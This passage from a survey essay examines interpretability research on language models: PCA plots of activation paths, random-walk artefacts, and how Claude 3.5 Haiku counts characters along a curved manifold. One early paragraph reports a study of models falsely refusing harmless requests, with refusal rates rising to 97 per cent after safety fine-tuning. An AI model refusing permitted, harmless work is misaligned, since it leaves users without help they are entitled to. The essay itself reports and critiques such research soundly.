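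Their formal definition instead gives every layer of every prompt its own dot, and their main plots follow it. For three Llama models answering questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the dots spread outwards along a smooth curve in order of depth. Much of this pattern is probably due to vector length. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average vector length grows about a hundredfold, from 9.26 at the first recorded state to 941.86 at the last. Without rescaling, the late states therefore dominate the axes, as they did in Ning and colleagues' maps.

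Liu and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that its results are stable. They compared 450 prompts with and without a final question mark and found that positions along the first principal component correlated above 0.98 between the two versions at every layer. This is useful, but it doesn't rule out an artefact of PCA, which would be just as stable.

They use FlowLens to study why models refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B with a growing share of safety examples, and false refusals rose from 63 per cent with no safety examples to 97 per cent with only safety examples. As the share grew, the cosine between each model's third PCA direction and that of the model trained without safety data fell from 1.0 to 0.75. The first value is 1.0 by definition because it compares that model with itself. Comparing it with a second model, trained on different examples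 but also without safety data, would show how much of the fall is ordinary variation between training runs.

They then added a term to the training loss that acts on the geometry, and the model's score on XSTest, a test of false refusals, rose from 0.51 to 0.86. It is unclear why this worked. They describe the term in their summary as a penalty on variance that is too concentrated in a few directions, but the formula is minus the share of variance in the top few directions, so training to lower the loss rewards concentration.

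### The same layer across a chain of reasoning

The first question about a reasoning path is whether it depends on the reasoning or just on the subject. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to separate the two. They had GPT-5 write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps and then rewrite them on 20 topics in four languages, for 2,430 texts in all. They ran the texts through six models and averaged the final-layer states over the tokens of each step to get one point per step.

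They compared paths in the full space in three ways. Position is the vector itself, and velocity is the difference between one step's vector and the next. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points, so a sharp bend gives a high value. These are the average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba:

| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
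|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Velocity, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A path's position depends mostly on the language of the text, while the paths of texts with the same logic bend at the same places. The other five models gave similar numbers, with curvature similarities of 0.46 to 0.58 for texts with the same logic.

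Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that models absorb logical structure and do more than imitate the surface of language. But the bends could come from sentence length and type. If one version of an argument has a long conditional at step 4 and a short conclusion at step 5, the other probably does too, and the average over a short sentence is noisier than the average over a long one. Shuffling doesn't rule this out, because it moves the long and short sentences along with the logic. Texts with matched sentence lengths and different logic would be a better control.

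In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) asked whether larger models follow different paths. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B each worked through 7,473 maths problems, 5,000 Supreme Court opinions, 500 science questions and 164 programming tasks. This gave more than 25,000 paths, each made up of one final-layer state per generated token. In the main result, the number of PCA components needed to hold 95 per cent of the variance for law fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, a drop Anderson calls crystallisation. The number stayed at 501 for maths and went from 237 to 235 for science.

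Anderson calculated these figures from the first state of each path, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they describe the questions rather than the reasoning. The number 501 also appears three times, in two models whose vectors have different lengths, which looks more like a ceiling in the calculation than a coincidence. If there is a ceiling, the fall for law could be larger than reported, and the lack of change for maths could be an artefact.

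Another of Anderson's measures, the average cosine between one step and the next, does use the whole path. It came out at about −0.4 for every subject and both sizes. Anderson suggests that attention and MLP layers push in opposite directions, but the path runs across tokens at a single layer, so it doesn't record the alternation between sublayers. Independent states would give almost the same value. If three points $a$, $b$ and $c$ are unrelated, the steps $b - a$ and $c - b$ both contain $b$, with opposite signs, and their average cosine in a high-dimensional space is −0.5. So −0.4 mostly indicates that the final-layer state changes a great deal from one token to the next, which is unsurprising because that state is used to predict a different token each time.

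Anderson also trained a network to predict the last state of a path from its beginning. A second small network identified the right answer token from the predicted state in 63.6 per cent of held-out legal cases, 10 percentage points above the baselines. Using held-out cases makes this a proper test, but the model has already processed the whole opinion by the start of the path and may well have identified its subject.

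### Base models and reasoning models compared

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained to reason at length. They used three sets of maths problems and one of general knowledge questions, and took the state at the last token of each sentence from one layer per model.

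The pictures were made with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that trains a network to place chosen pairs of states close together and other pairs far apart. Here the close pairs were neighbouring sentences. In the example shown for Qwen 14B, the base model's path jumps back and forth among a few nearby regions, while the reasoning model's path moves through separate clusters in order and finishes in a compact one. Because CEBRA is trained to place neighbouring sentences close together, only the difference between the two models is informative.

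They then fitted a model in which the path is always in one of several regimes. Each regime has its own linear rule for the next point, and there are fixed probabilities of moving from one regime to another. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| Models | Chance of staying in a regime, base → reasoning | Distance from even switching | Effective number of regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 4.60 → 4.65 |
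| Qwen 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 2.60 → 5.30 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 3.00 → 5.80 |
| Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 5.25 → 5.59 |

The paper's title mentions persistent states, but persistence rose clearly only for the Llama pair, and somewhat for the largest pair. Harrasse and colleagues put most weight on the middle column, which measures how far the switching probabilities are from equal. This measure rose for every pair.

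The distance from even switching adds little to the other two columns, the chance of staying in a regime and the number of regimes. If staying is the only move with more than an even share of the probability, the distance equals the chance of staying minus one over the number of regimes. For the Qwen 14B base model that is 0.78 − 1/3.00 = 0.45, against a reported 0.43, and all eight values in the column fit the formula to within 0.02. So the finding is that reasoning models use more regimes, stay in them longer, or both. Text length might explain the extra regimes, because reasoning models usually write much longer answers and the criterion used to choose the number of regimes (BIC) tends to select more of them when there is more data.

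The study has better controls than most. The difference in organisation remained when the researchers kept only problems that both models solved. The differences in persistence and switching also remained when they trained CEBRA on pairs of non-adjacent sentences. Shuffling the sentences made the regimes much shorter and removed their advantage in predicting the next state.

They also nudged a base model's residual stream towards the transitions of its reasoning counterpart, and the model then solved some problems that it had consistently failed. However, results on problems that a model always fails can only improve, so we would need to know how often an equally large nudge in a random direction helps. A second application drops partial answers that spend time in regimes associated with failure. It beat majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 points on average across all 12. The scoring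 combines several signals, but the result does suggest that the regimes carry some information about whether an answer will be right.

### Why PCA draws a random walk as a smooth curve

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that PCA gives every long random walk in a high-dimensional space the same smooth shape. The paper studied how a network's parameters move during training, but the proof applies whatever the walk represents.

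Start at the origin and add $n$ random steps of length one, in a space with far more than $n$ dimensions. Random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two different steps is close to zero. The position after $s$ steps and the position after $t$ steps then have a dot product equal to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. For four steps, the table of dot products and its inverse are

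$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\1&2&2&2\\1&2&3&3\\1&2&3&4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 2&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

PCA needs only this table. Once the data are centred, the positions along each component form an eigenvector of the table, and the variance along that component is proportional to the eigenvalue. The table does not depend on which directions the walk took, so every such walk produces the same picture.

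The inverse has the same eigenvectors, and they are easier to find there. Away from the ends, multiplying a sequence $u$ by $G^{-1}$ turns each entry into $2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1}$. If $u_t = \cos(at)$, the identity $\cos(a(t-1)) + \cos(a(t+1)) = 2\cos(a)\cos(at)$ makes this equal to $2(1 - \cos a)\,u_t$, which is the original sequence multiplied by a constant. Cosine waves are therefore eigenvectors. For a long, centred walk, the waves that fit are those with a whole number of half-periods, so $a = \pi k/n$ for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein handle the ends by showing that these matrices approach a type whose eigenvectors are always waves.) The eigenvalues of the original table are the reciprocals

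$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left(1 - \cos(\pi k/n)\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The series $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$, so component $k$ accounts for $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance. The first component accounts for 61 per cent, the second for 15 and the third for 7.

The spread along a component is the square root of its variance, so it falls as $1/k$. With $\theta = \pi t/n$, the walk's positions on the first two components are $p_1 = A\cos\theta$ and $p_2 = \tfrac{A}{2}\cos 2\theta$. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$,

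$$p_2 = \frac{p_1^2}{A} - \frac{A}{2}$$

which is a parabola. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves, the figures that two oscillations of different frequency draw together. In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots matched these curves closely.

The result holds for steps from any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. A layer path with 64 states in 4,096 dimensions meets the condition on dimensions. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before. The steps of a layer path get longer, which changes the curve's shape predictably. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk with shrinking steps, and its curve had a long tail where the steps were long. Reversing a path doesn't change the shape of its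 PCA curve, so growing steps put the tail at the end of the path. We should therefore expect random directions and growing steps to produce a layer path that bends early, then straightens and stretches.

The result also weakens claims that reasoning uses only a few dimensions. A random walk takes every step in a new direction, yet three components hold 83 per cent of its variance. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates dimension from distances between neighbouring points instead, and often finds fewer than ten dimensions in the later layers. But a random walk has only about two dimensions by that measure. Its distance from its starting point grows as the square root of the number of steps, so the number of its points within a radius $r$ grows as $r^2$, as it would on a flat surface. Ma and colleagues compare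 their paths with the model's vocabulary embeddings, which have no order. A random walk of the same length would be a more suitable comparison.

PCA is less likely to draw smooth curves for token-by-token reasoning paths. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed walks that are pulled back towards a centre, where each state is a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the previous one plus a random move. Such a walk resembles a free one for about $1/(\alpha(2 - \alpha))$ steps and then wanders around the centre at a roughly fixed distance. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the smooth curves were no longer recognisable. The average cosine between successive steps in such a walk is $-\alpha/2$, so Anderson's −0.4 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.8$. That walk resembles a free one for only about one token, and PCA should draw it as a cloud. Smooth curves are more likely when a researcher averages over sentences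 or otherwise gives neighbouring points more in common.

### Phantom oscillations

Shinn showed in 2023 that PCA produces such waves not only from random walks but also from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape at slightly different times, and called the waves phantom oscillations. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that almost everything we measure changes slowly over time or space, so very different datasets can have similar components. They add that more elaborate methods have the same weakness. jPCA, which looks specifically for rotations in neural recordings, can find them where none exist, and the results of contrastive methods such as CEBRA depend on the choice of pairs.

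An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of timing with a short calculation. Suppose that every neuron carries the same signal $z(t)$ with its own strength $a_i$ and a small delay or advance $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t)$$

and PCA finds a second component shaped like the slope of the signal, although there is only one signal. Something similar could happen with reasoning texts. If the same change occurs at sentence 5 in one answer and sentence 7 in another, lining the answers up by sentence number may add components that correspond to no separate process.

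Researchers have misread these shapes before. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* gives as examples a study of how networks train that found unexplained oscillations and a 1994 book on human genetics that found periodic patterns in its data.

### When the turn in a curve is real

A path with this shape can still be meaningful, but we can't distinguish it from a random walk by looking at the plot alone. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, while it trained. Their path strongly resembled a random walk, with some extra movement along the first component, yet the network was learning and reached 71 per cent accuracy.

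Some researchers who study training argue that the curve can mark real stages. In a few systems, they have noticed that the first component tracks how far development has progressed, and that the parabola turns near the middle of the change rather than the middle of the elapsed time. This could happen if, for example, a path hardly moves for 80 steps and then takes 20 steps of equal length in random directions. Solving the same eigenvector problem for this path puts the turn at about step 87, well inside the active period. If all 100 steps were the same length, the turn would be at step 50.

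So the turn indicates when the path moved most. In this example, though, the directions are random, and a graph of step length against time would show the burst more directly. To claim that a turn marks a new stage of computation, a researcher needs another measurement that changes at the same point, such as the model's accuracy.

### Which findings survive, and how to test a path

*The purposeful drunkard*, a 2025 post, describes the random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. Judged against it, the main findings look like this:

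| Finding | Would a random walk produce it? | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth layer paths (Fernando and Guitchounts; Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Different prompts follow nearly the same path |
| About 11 turns per coordinate (Fernando and Guitchounts) | Yes | Very little |
| Reasoning in few dimensions (Ma and colleagues) | Yes, in about two | Differences between models, if they exceed those between matched walks |
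| Similar bends in texts with the same logic (Zhou and colleagues) | No | The similarity, though sentence length may explain it |
| Opposed successive steps (Anderson) | No, it gives zero | Independent states give nearly the same value |
| More regimes in reasoning models (Harrasse and colleagues) | Unclear | The difference between models, though text length may explain it |

Shuffling the order of the states is the most common control, but it is a weak one. It destroys the smoothness of any path in which each state depends on earlier ones, including a random walk, so a difference between the real and shuffled paths shows only that this dependence exists. A stricter baseline keeps the measured length of every step but gives each step a random direction. This takes a few lines of code for a layer path. If the randomised curve looks the same as the real one, the real curve shows nothing about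 the model beyond its step lengths.

A path that appears to loop back in a plot may not have returned to its earlier state in the full space. After 1,000 random steps of length one, the walk is about 32 units from its start, yet its first and last points fall in the same place in a plot of the second principal component against the fourth. The distance between the two original vectors shows whether the path has returned close to an earlier state.

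Held-out prompts show whether different texts share a path. A researcher can fit the PCA axes on half of the prompts and plot the other half. A random walk in 4,096 dimensions would have about 76 per cent of its variance along its own top two axes but only about 0.05 per cent along two axes fitted to an unrelated walk, so its plotted path would shrink almost to a point. The layer paths of Fernando and Guitchounts would very likely pass this test, because 1,000 of them already lie close together on shared axes. This agreement between prompts is the best-supported feature of their plot. It means the layers add vectors in similar directions whatever the passage, which could reflect shared computation or just a constant vector that each layer adds for every text.

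A researcher can test whether the model uses the plotted position by moving a real state along the plotted directions and comparing the effect on the output with that of equally large moves in random directions.

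## A curve in six dimensions: how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports tests of this kind on a curve inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The paper examines how the model predicts line breaks in text of fixed width, such as old emails, source code and court rulings. The model receives this text only as a sequence of tokens, so it can't see the right-hand edge as a person can, and no token includes a count of its characters. It therefore has to work out the length of the current line, compare it with the width of the earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

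In the main example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last line has reached 42 characters with the word "called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit, and the model assigns a line break a probability of 0.79. To study the behaviour on more text, the researchers stripped the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

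### From 150 averages to a curve

The character count of a token is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token itself. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance in this count ($R^2 = 0.985$). This fit shows that the count rises steadily along one direction, which can happen whether the model stores the count along a straight line or a curve.

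Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, for each count from 1 to 150. The first six principal components of these 150 average vectors capture 95 per cent of their variance. In a three-dimensional plot of components 1 to 3, the averages form a curve like a helix. In a plot of components 4 to 6, they form a more complicated twist. Both plots show the same curve. Position along it depends only on the character count, but the curve bends through six dimensions of the residual stream.

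The 95 per cent figure applies to the averages. Averaging removes nearly everything else that a token's vector carries, including which word it is, so the plotted curve is much thinner than the data. Classifiers that the researchers trained to read the count from single tokens after layer 1 were typically off by about five characters.

A second method led to the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues had trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to learn a dictionary of ten million features without giving it any character counts. Ten of these features respond to ranges of the count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. At most counts, two features are active at once. Rebuilding the vectors from these ten features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's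 direction.

### Ringing

A heat map of the cosine similarity between every pair of averages has a bright band along the diagonal, because neighbouring counts have similar vectors. Farther from the diagonal, the similarity drops below zero, and farther still it rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a term from signal processing for the oscillation that follows a sharp peak.

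They explain it with a toy example. Take 150 points spaced evenly around a circle, and give each a vector that is similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. Now look for the best approximation in five. The similarity of two points depends only on how far apart they are on the circle, and the eigenvectors of any such table of similarities are sine and cosine waves. For a single narrow peak, the best approximation keeps the slowest waves. The point at angle $\theta$ keeps a constant, $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. If the original peak is very narrow, these waves have nearly equal weight, and two points separated by an angle $\Delta$ have a similarity of about

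$$s(\Delta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

The similarity between two points is 1 when they coincide and falls to zero when they are 72 degrees, or 30 points, apart. It reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. In 150 dimensions, faster waves cancelled these swings, so all of these distant similarities were zero. The swings appear here because the faster waves have been dropped.

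A flat plot of the toy circle also distorts the distances between points. Plotting $\cos\theta$ against $\sin\theta$ gives a ring, in which opposite points are the farthest apart. In the five-dimensional space, opposite points are 1.26 apart, while points separated by 104 degrees are 1.58 apart, so the ring reverses the order of these distances. Plotting $\cos 2\theta$ against $\sin 2\theta$ is worse, because it puts opposite points on top of each other. Haiku's curve has the same problem, with 15 possible flat plots from pairs of its six components, and even a three-dimensional plot leaves out half of the components.

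Haiku's curve is close to the toy version. Pure waves explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of PCA components, even though the waves do not capture how the ranges widen at higher counts.

### A simulation of points on a sphere

The web version of the paper includes an interactive simulation in which ringing appears without any language model. One hundred points sit on a sphere in six dimensions, in a fixed circular order. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side in that order and repels all the others, and friction gradually brings them to rest. One panel shows the curve projected into three dimensions, and the reader can drag the curve to rotate it. A second panel shows a heat map of the dot products between all pairs of points. The reader can restart the points from new positions, set the number of dimensions anywhere from three to eight,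 and widen or narrow the zone of attraction.

The points settle into a rippled loop, and the heat map develops two rings. Adding dimensions or narrowing the zone makes the curve bend more. In three dimensions it looks like the seam of a baseball, a shape other researchers have found in PCA plots of colours, dates and years. The points sometimes get stuck in a poor arrangement, but widening the zone and then narrowing it again usually frees them.

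The force formula in the appendix does not quite match this description. As printed, the attraction falls to zero at the third neighbour and becomes a repulsion beyond it, so either the formula contains a misprint or the attractive zone is narrower than described. This matters little for the main point, because the toy circle produces the same ripples by a different method. Ripples tend to appear whenever many ordered points are packed into a few dimensions, so finding them in Haiku is weak evidence about how the model uses the count.

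### Rotating one curve onto another

At each line-break token, the model represents the width of the line that has just ended on a similar curve. To detect that the current line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current character count with that width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this, which they call boundary heads.

The researchers trained classifiers for each character count and each line width, then drew two three-dimensional PCA plots of the directions the classifiers had learned. The first plot shows both sets of directions in the residual stream. For the second, they multiplied the count directions by one boundary head's query matrix and the width directions by its key matrix, which gives the vectors whose dot products determine the head's attention. The two curves are separate in the first plot, but one is rotated onto the other in the second.

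Heat maps of the same vectors show the size of the change. In the residual stream, a count is most similar to the equal line width, but Gurnee and colleagues report a peak cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the peak is close to 1 and occurs where the count is slightly below the width. So when a line is almost full, the head attends strongly to the previous line break.

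The extra dimensions make this possible. Suppose that a count and a width each have a position on a circle, at angles $\theta_{\text{count}}$ and $\theta_{\text{width}}$, and that the head rotates the first by a fixed angle $\delta$. The dot product is then proportional to

$$\cos(\theta_{\text{count}} + \delta - \theta_{\text{width}})$$

which peaks when the count is a fixed distance short of the width, whatever the width is. One matrix can rotate the slow and fast waves together, by $\delta$ and $2\delta$, and so slide the whole curve along itself. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the dot product would be a multiple of count times width. That product just keeps growing along the line and has no peak near the end.

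Two checks support this picture. A random head from the same layer showed almost no structure, which suggests that the two curves don't look similar merely because they are projected into fewer dimensions. A head's query and key vectors have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and that reduction could raise similarity by itself. The alignment doesn't follow from the ripples either, because no matrix can shift a typical curve from the particle simulation along its own length.

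The model uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset. On real text, each head's attention to the line break peaks at a different distance from the edge, as the analysis of the weights predicted. One head's output would be ambiguous on its own. The first head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Plotted on two principal components, which hold 92 per cent of the variance, each head's output traces a nearly straight line. The sum of the outputs traces a curve along which the remaining lengths are evenly spaced.

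Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions. A plane in a three-dimensional PCA plot therefore separates the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real tokens, this plane ranks a position that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's guess about the next word rather than from the geometry.

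### Deleting and replacing the count

The helix alone does not show that the model uses the count, because PCA tends to produce waves from any smoothly changing family of vectors, and from random walks. The evidence that the model uses the curve therefore depends on interventions.

In the first, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the leading PCA directions of the 150 averages from the residual stream at one early layer. This greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size. The narrow effect also suggests that these directions don't carry much other information in superposition. If they did, deleting them should have damaged other predictions.

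The second experiment replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. If $a$ is the real activation and $\mu_c$ is the average for count $c$, the new activation at the last word is

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, leaving the rest of the token's activation unchanged. In their grid, Fernando and Guitchounts instead overwrote all but two coordinates with averages. Gurnee and colleagues made the change at three neighbouring early layers and set the count for the previous word, "also", six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing the activation only within the six plotted dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. They got similar results when they deleted and replaced the number of characters remaining.

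They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that measure line length also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters, and the disruption correlated with how much they diverted the heads' attention.

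These experiments are good evidence that Haiku reads the count from this subspace, but weaker evidence about the curve's shape, because a substitution replaces one average with another without testing the path between them. The substitution result also comes from a single prompt.

### Attempts to reproduce the curve in open models

Outside researchers cannot examine Haiku's activations, so several groups looked for the curve in models whose parameters are public. The widest comparison is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which uses 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Model size did not determine how well a model predicted the line breaks. GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7 per cent of them, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent. T-Tech suspects that the difference comes from the training data.

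In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear regression recovered the count best at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.79. Three PCA components explained 97 per cent of the variance among the averages, which formed a helix-like curve. However, this percentage is a poor guide to how well a model represents the count. Gemma-3-4B had the highest percentage of the seven models compared, at 98.2, but the regression recovered the count from single tokens with an $R^2$ of only 0.49.

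T-Tech also measured how steadily the averages rotate in the plane of the first two components. In Llama, 99 per cent of the steps turned in the same direction, and a steady rotation with a period of about 155 characters fitted the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.98. But the curve that PCA produces for a random walk of 150 steps also turns the same way throughout, and its best-fitting steady rotation has a period of about 184 steps and an $R^2$ of 0.98. Only the period distinguishes Llama's curve from the random walk. T-Tech did not intervene on any model, so its results show where the count can be read but not whether the models use it.

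Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran the missing interventions on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured error as the number of characters between the model's first predicted line break and the correct width. Deleting the three leading PCA directions at layer 5 raised the error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random directions had no effect.

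Todd and colleagues then constructed an ideal helix by fitting one direction to the count and two more to a sine and a cosine with a period of 155 characters. Individual tokens follow this helix fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.69, yet deleting the three directions barely harmed the model's predictions on lines of up to 150 characters. Two sets of three directions can thus both give a helix-like plot, even though removing only one of them does much damage to the predictions. When the range was extended to 300 characters, the $R^2$ fell to 0.18 because the curve did not make a second turn, so "helix" describes the curve in Llama only loosely.

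The study's main experiment trained small additions to the model so that its activations moved closer to a chosen shape, without any training on the correct line breaks. The average errors over widths of up to 300 characters were:

| What the training aimed for | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| Correct text, as in ordinary training | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix in the three fitted directions | 7.3 |
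| Exact count along one straight direction | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the three leading PCA directions | 13.2 |

Training towards the helix nearly halved the error, but training towards a straight line did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from making the count more precise. The helix hardly helped in the PCA directions, where the model's own curve lies. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the plotted helix.

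The rotation by query and key weights has a clearer counterpart in Llama 3.1 70B. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave the model texts containing several random strings of equal length, and it had to predict when the next string would end. Three attention heads compare the current position with the length of the earlier strings. In a joint PCA plot, the keys for each length and the queries for each position lie on similar curves, and each key is most similar to the queries from the matching position.

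To test where the model keeps the target length, the researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of strings 30, 40 or 50 characters long with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the next string at about the shorter length. Because the swap replaced the whole activation, it shows where the information is but not whether the curve carries it. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent replication, though it uses a different model and task.

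Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for such curves in four other ordered quantities: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. In two Gemma models and one Qwen model, clean curves appeared when the model could work out the quantity from nearby tokens. Quantities that required combining distant tokens or interpreting meaning gave higher-dimensional or incoherent shapes. Yet swapping activations within the subspaces affected how the models performed the tasks in every setting, so a model can depend on a subspace even if plotting it shows no clean curve.

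### Circles for months, weekdays and numbers

Conversely, a model can contain a tidy shape that it does not use for the obvious purpose. Language models place the months on a circle, and so do much simpler models that learn word vectors. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this to how often two months appear together in text, which depends only on the interval between them. The same condition produced waves in the toy circle. They prove that word vectors learned from such statistics lie on a circle, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that puts celestial objects on a sphere. A month circle can therefore come directly from the statistics of text, whether or not the model calculates with it.

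In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round a circle of months. They found the circle at the token for the month in the question, but not at the last token in layer 18, where the model combines the month with the interval. A circle for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the answer itself was already present.

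Their interventions show that the model instead adds ordinary numbers. They searched for a small subspace holding the answer in each task, then swapped its contents between tasks. When they moved the contents from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. When they moved the contents from the August question into a sum, the model output 14 or sometimes 114. This second swap worked in more than 60 per cent of cases and never produced the name of a month. The transfer is more convincing because the researchers had trained each subspace only on its own task.

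The numbers lie on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on each circle gives its remainder when divided by the period, so 17 is at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5 and at 7 on the circle of period 10. Feucht and colleagues located these circles using only addition problems, then rotated the model's state along them while it answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed to the predicted values. Deleting just 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while deleting all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86 per cent.

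The rotation changed the answers only when the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's own summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The swaps and the deleted neurons are stronger evidence because they do not depend on such large changes.

Todd and colleagues found that Llama correctly answered 36 per cent of a harder set of month questions, which used intervals of up to 95 months. Training it to make the number circles neater raised this to 73 per cent, slightly more than training on the right answers did. But copying only the neater circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37 per cent. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Those directions mainly represented the sum and lay outside the circles that the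 training had targeted.

None of these experiments tests whether the route along a curve matters. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Goodfire's post about the work, *manifold steering*, uses the days of the week as its example. Researchers usually change a model's answer by pushing its activation in a straight line, but a straight line between two days cuts across the inside of the circle they form, where no day lies. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such paths produced unnatural outputs. They also worked backwards, looking for changes to the activations that would make the outputs move naturally from one answer to the next, and the resulting paths followed the curve. These results are more direct evidence that shape matters than any plot of a helix or a circle.

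### The variable has to be known first

Gurnee and colleagues could compute the 150 averages only because they already knew which quantity to group the tokens by. They describe the method as straightforward for known continuous variables, but time-consuming for researchers and hard to apply to concepts that nobody can express as a number. They call their result an existence proof rather than a general recipe.

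The researchers first trained regressions and swapped activations. Although the task was simple, they made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They had not separated the current character count from the line width, and they did not expect the width to appear only at line breaks. They found the right variables with the help of an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on a single prompt.

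Even then, they found the features confusing until they tested them on text of known width. Many looked like vague "newline" features when the researchers read text that activated them. T-Tech had the same trouble with automatic labels for features in open models. The labels often sounded plausible but didn't show that the features tracked position. Graphs of average activation against the character count made this clear, but drawing one also requires knowing to plot the character count.

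## Plotting activations along directions with known meanings

A researcher who already knows what to look for does not need PCA to choose the axes. They can find a direction in activation space that stands for a word, a persona or a trait, and plot each activation by how far it extends along that direction. For an activation $h$ and a direction $d$, the position on the axis is

$$p = \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

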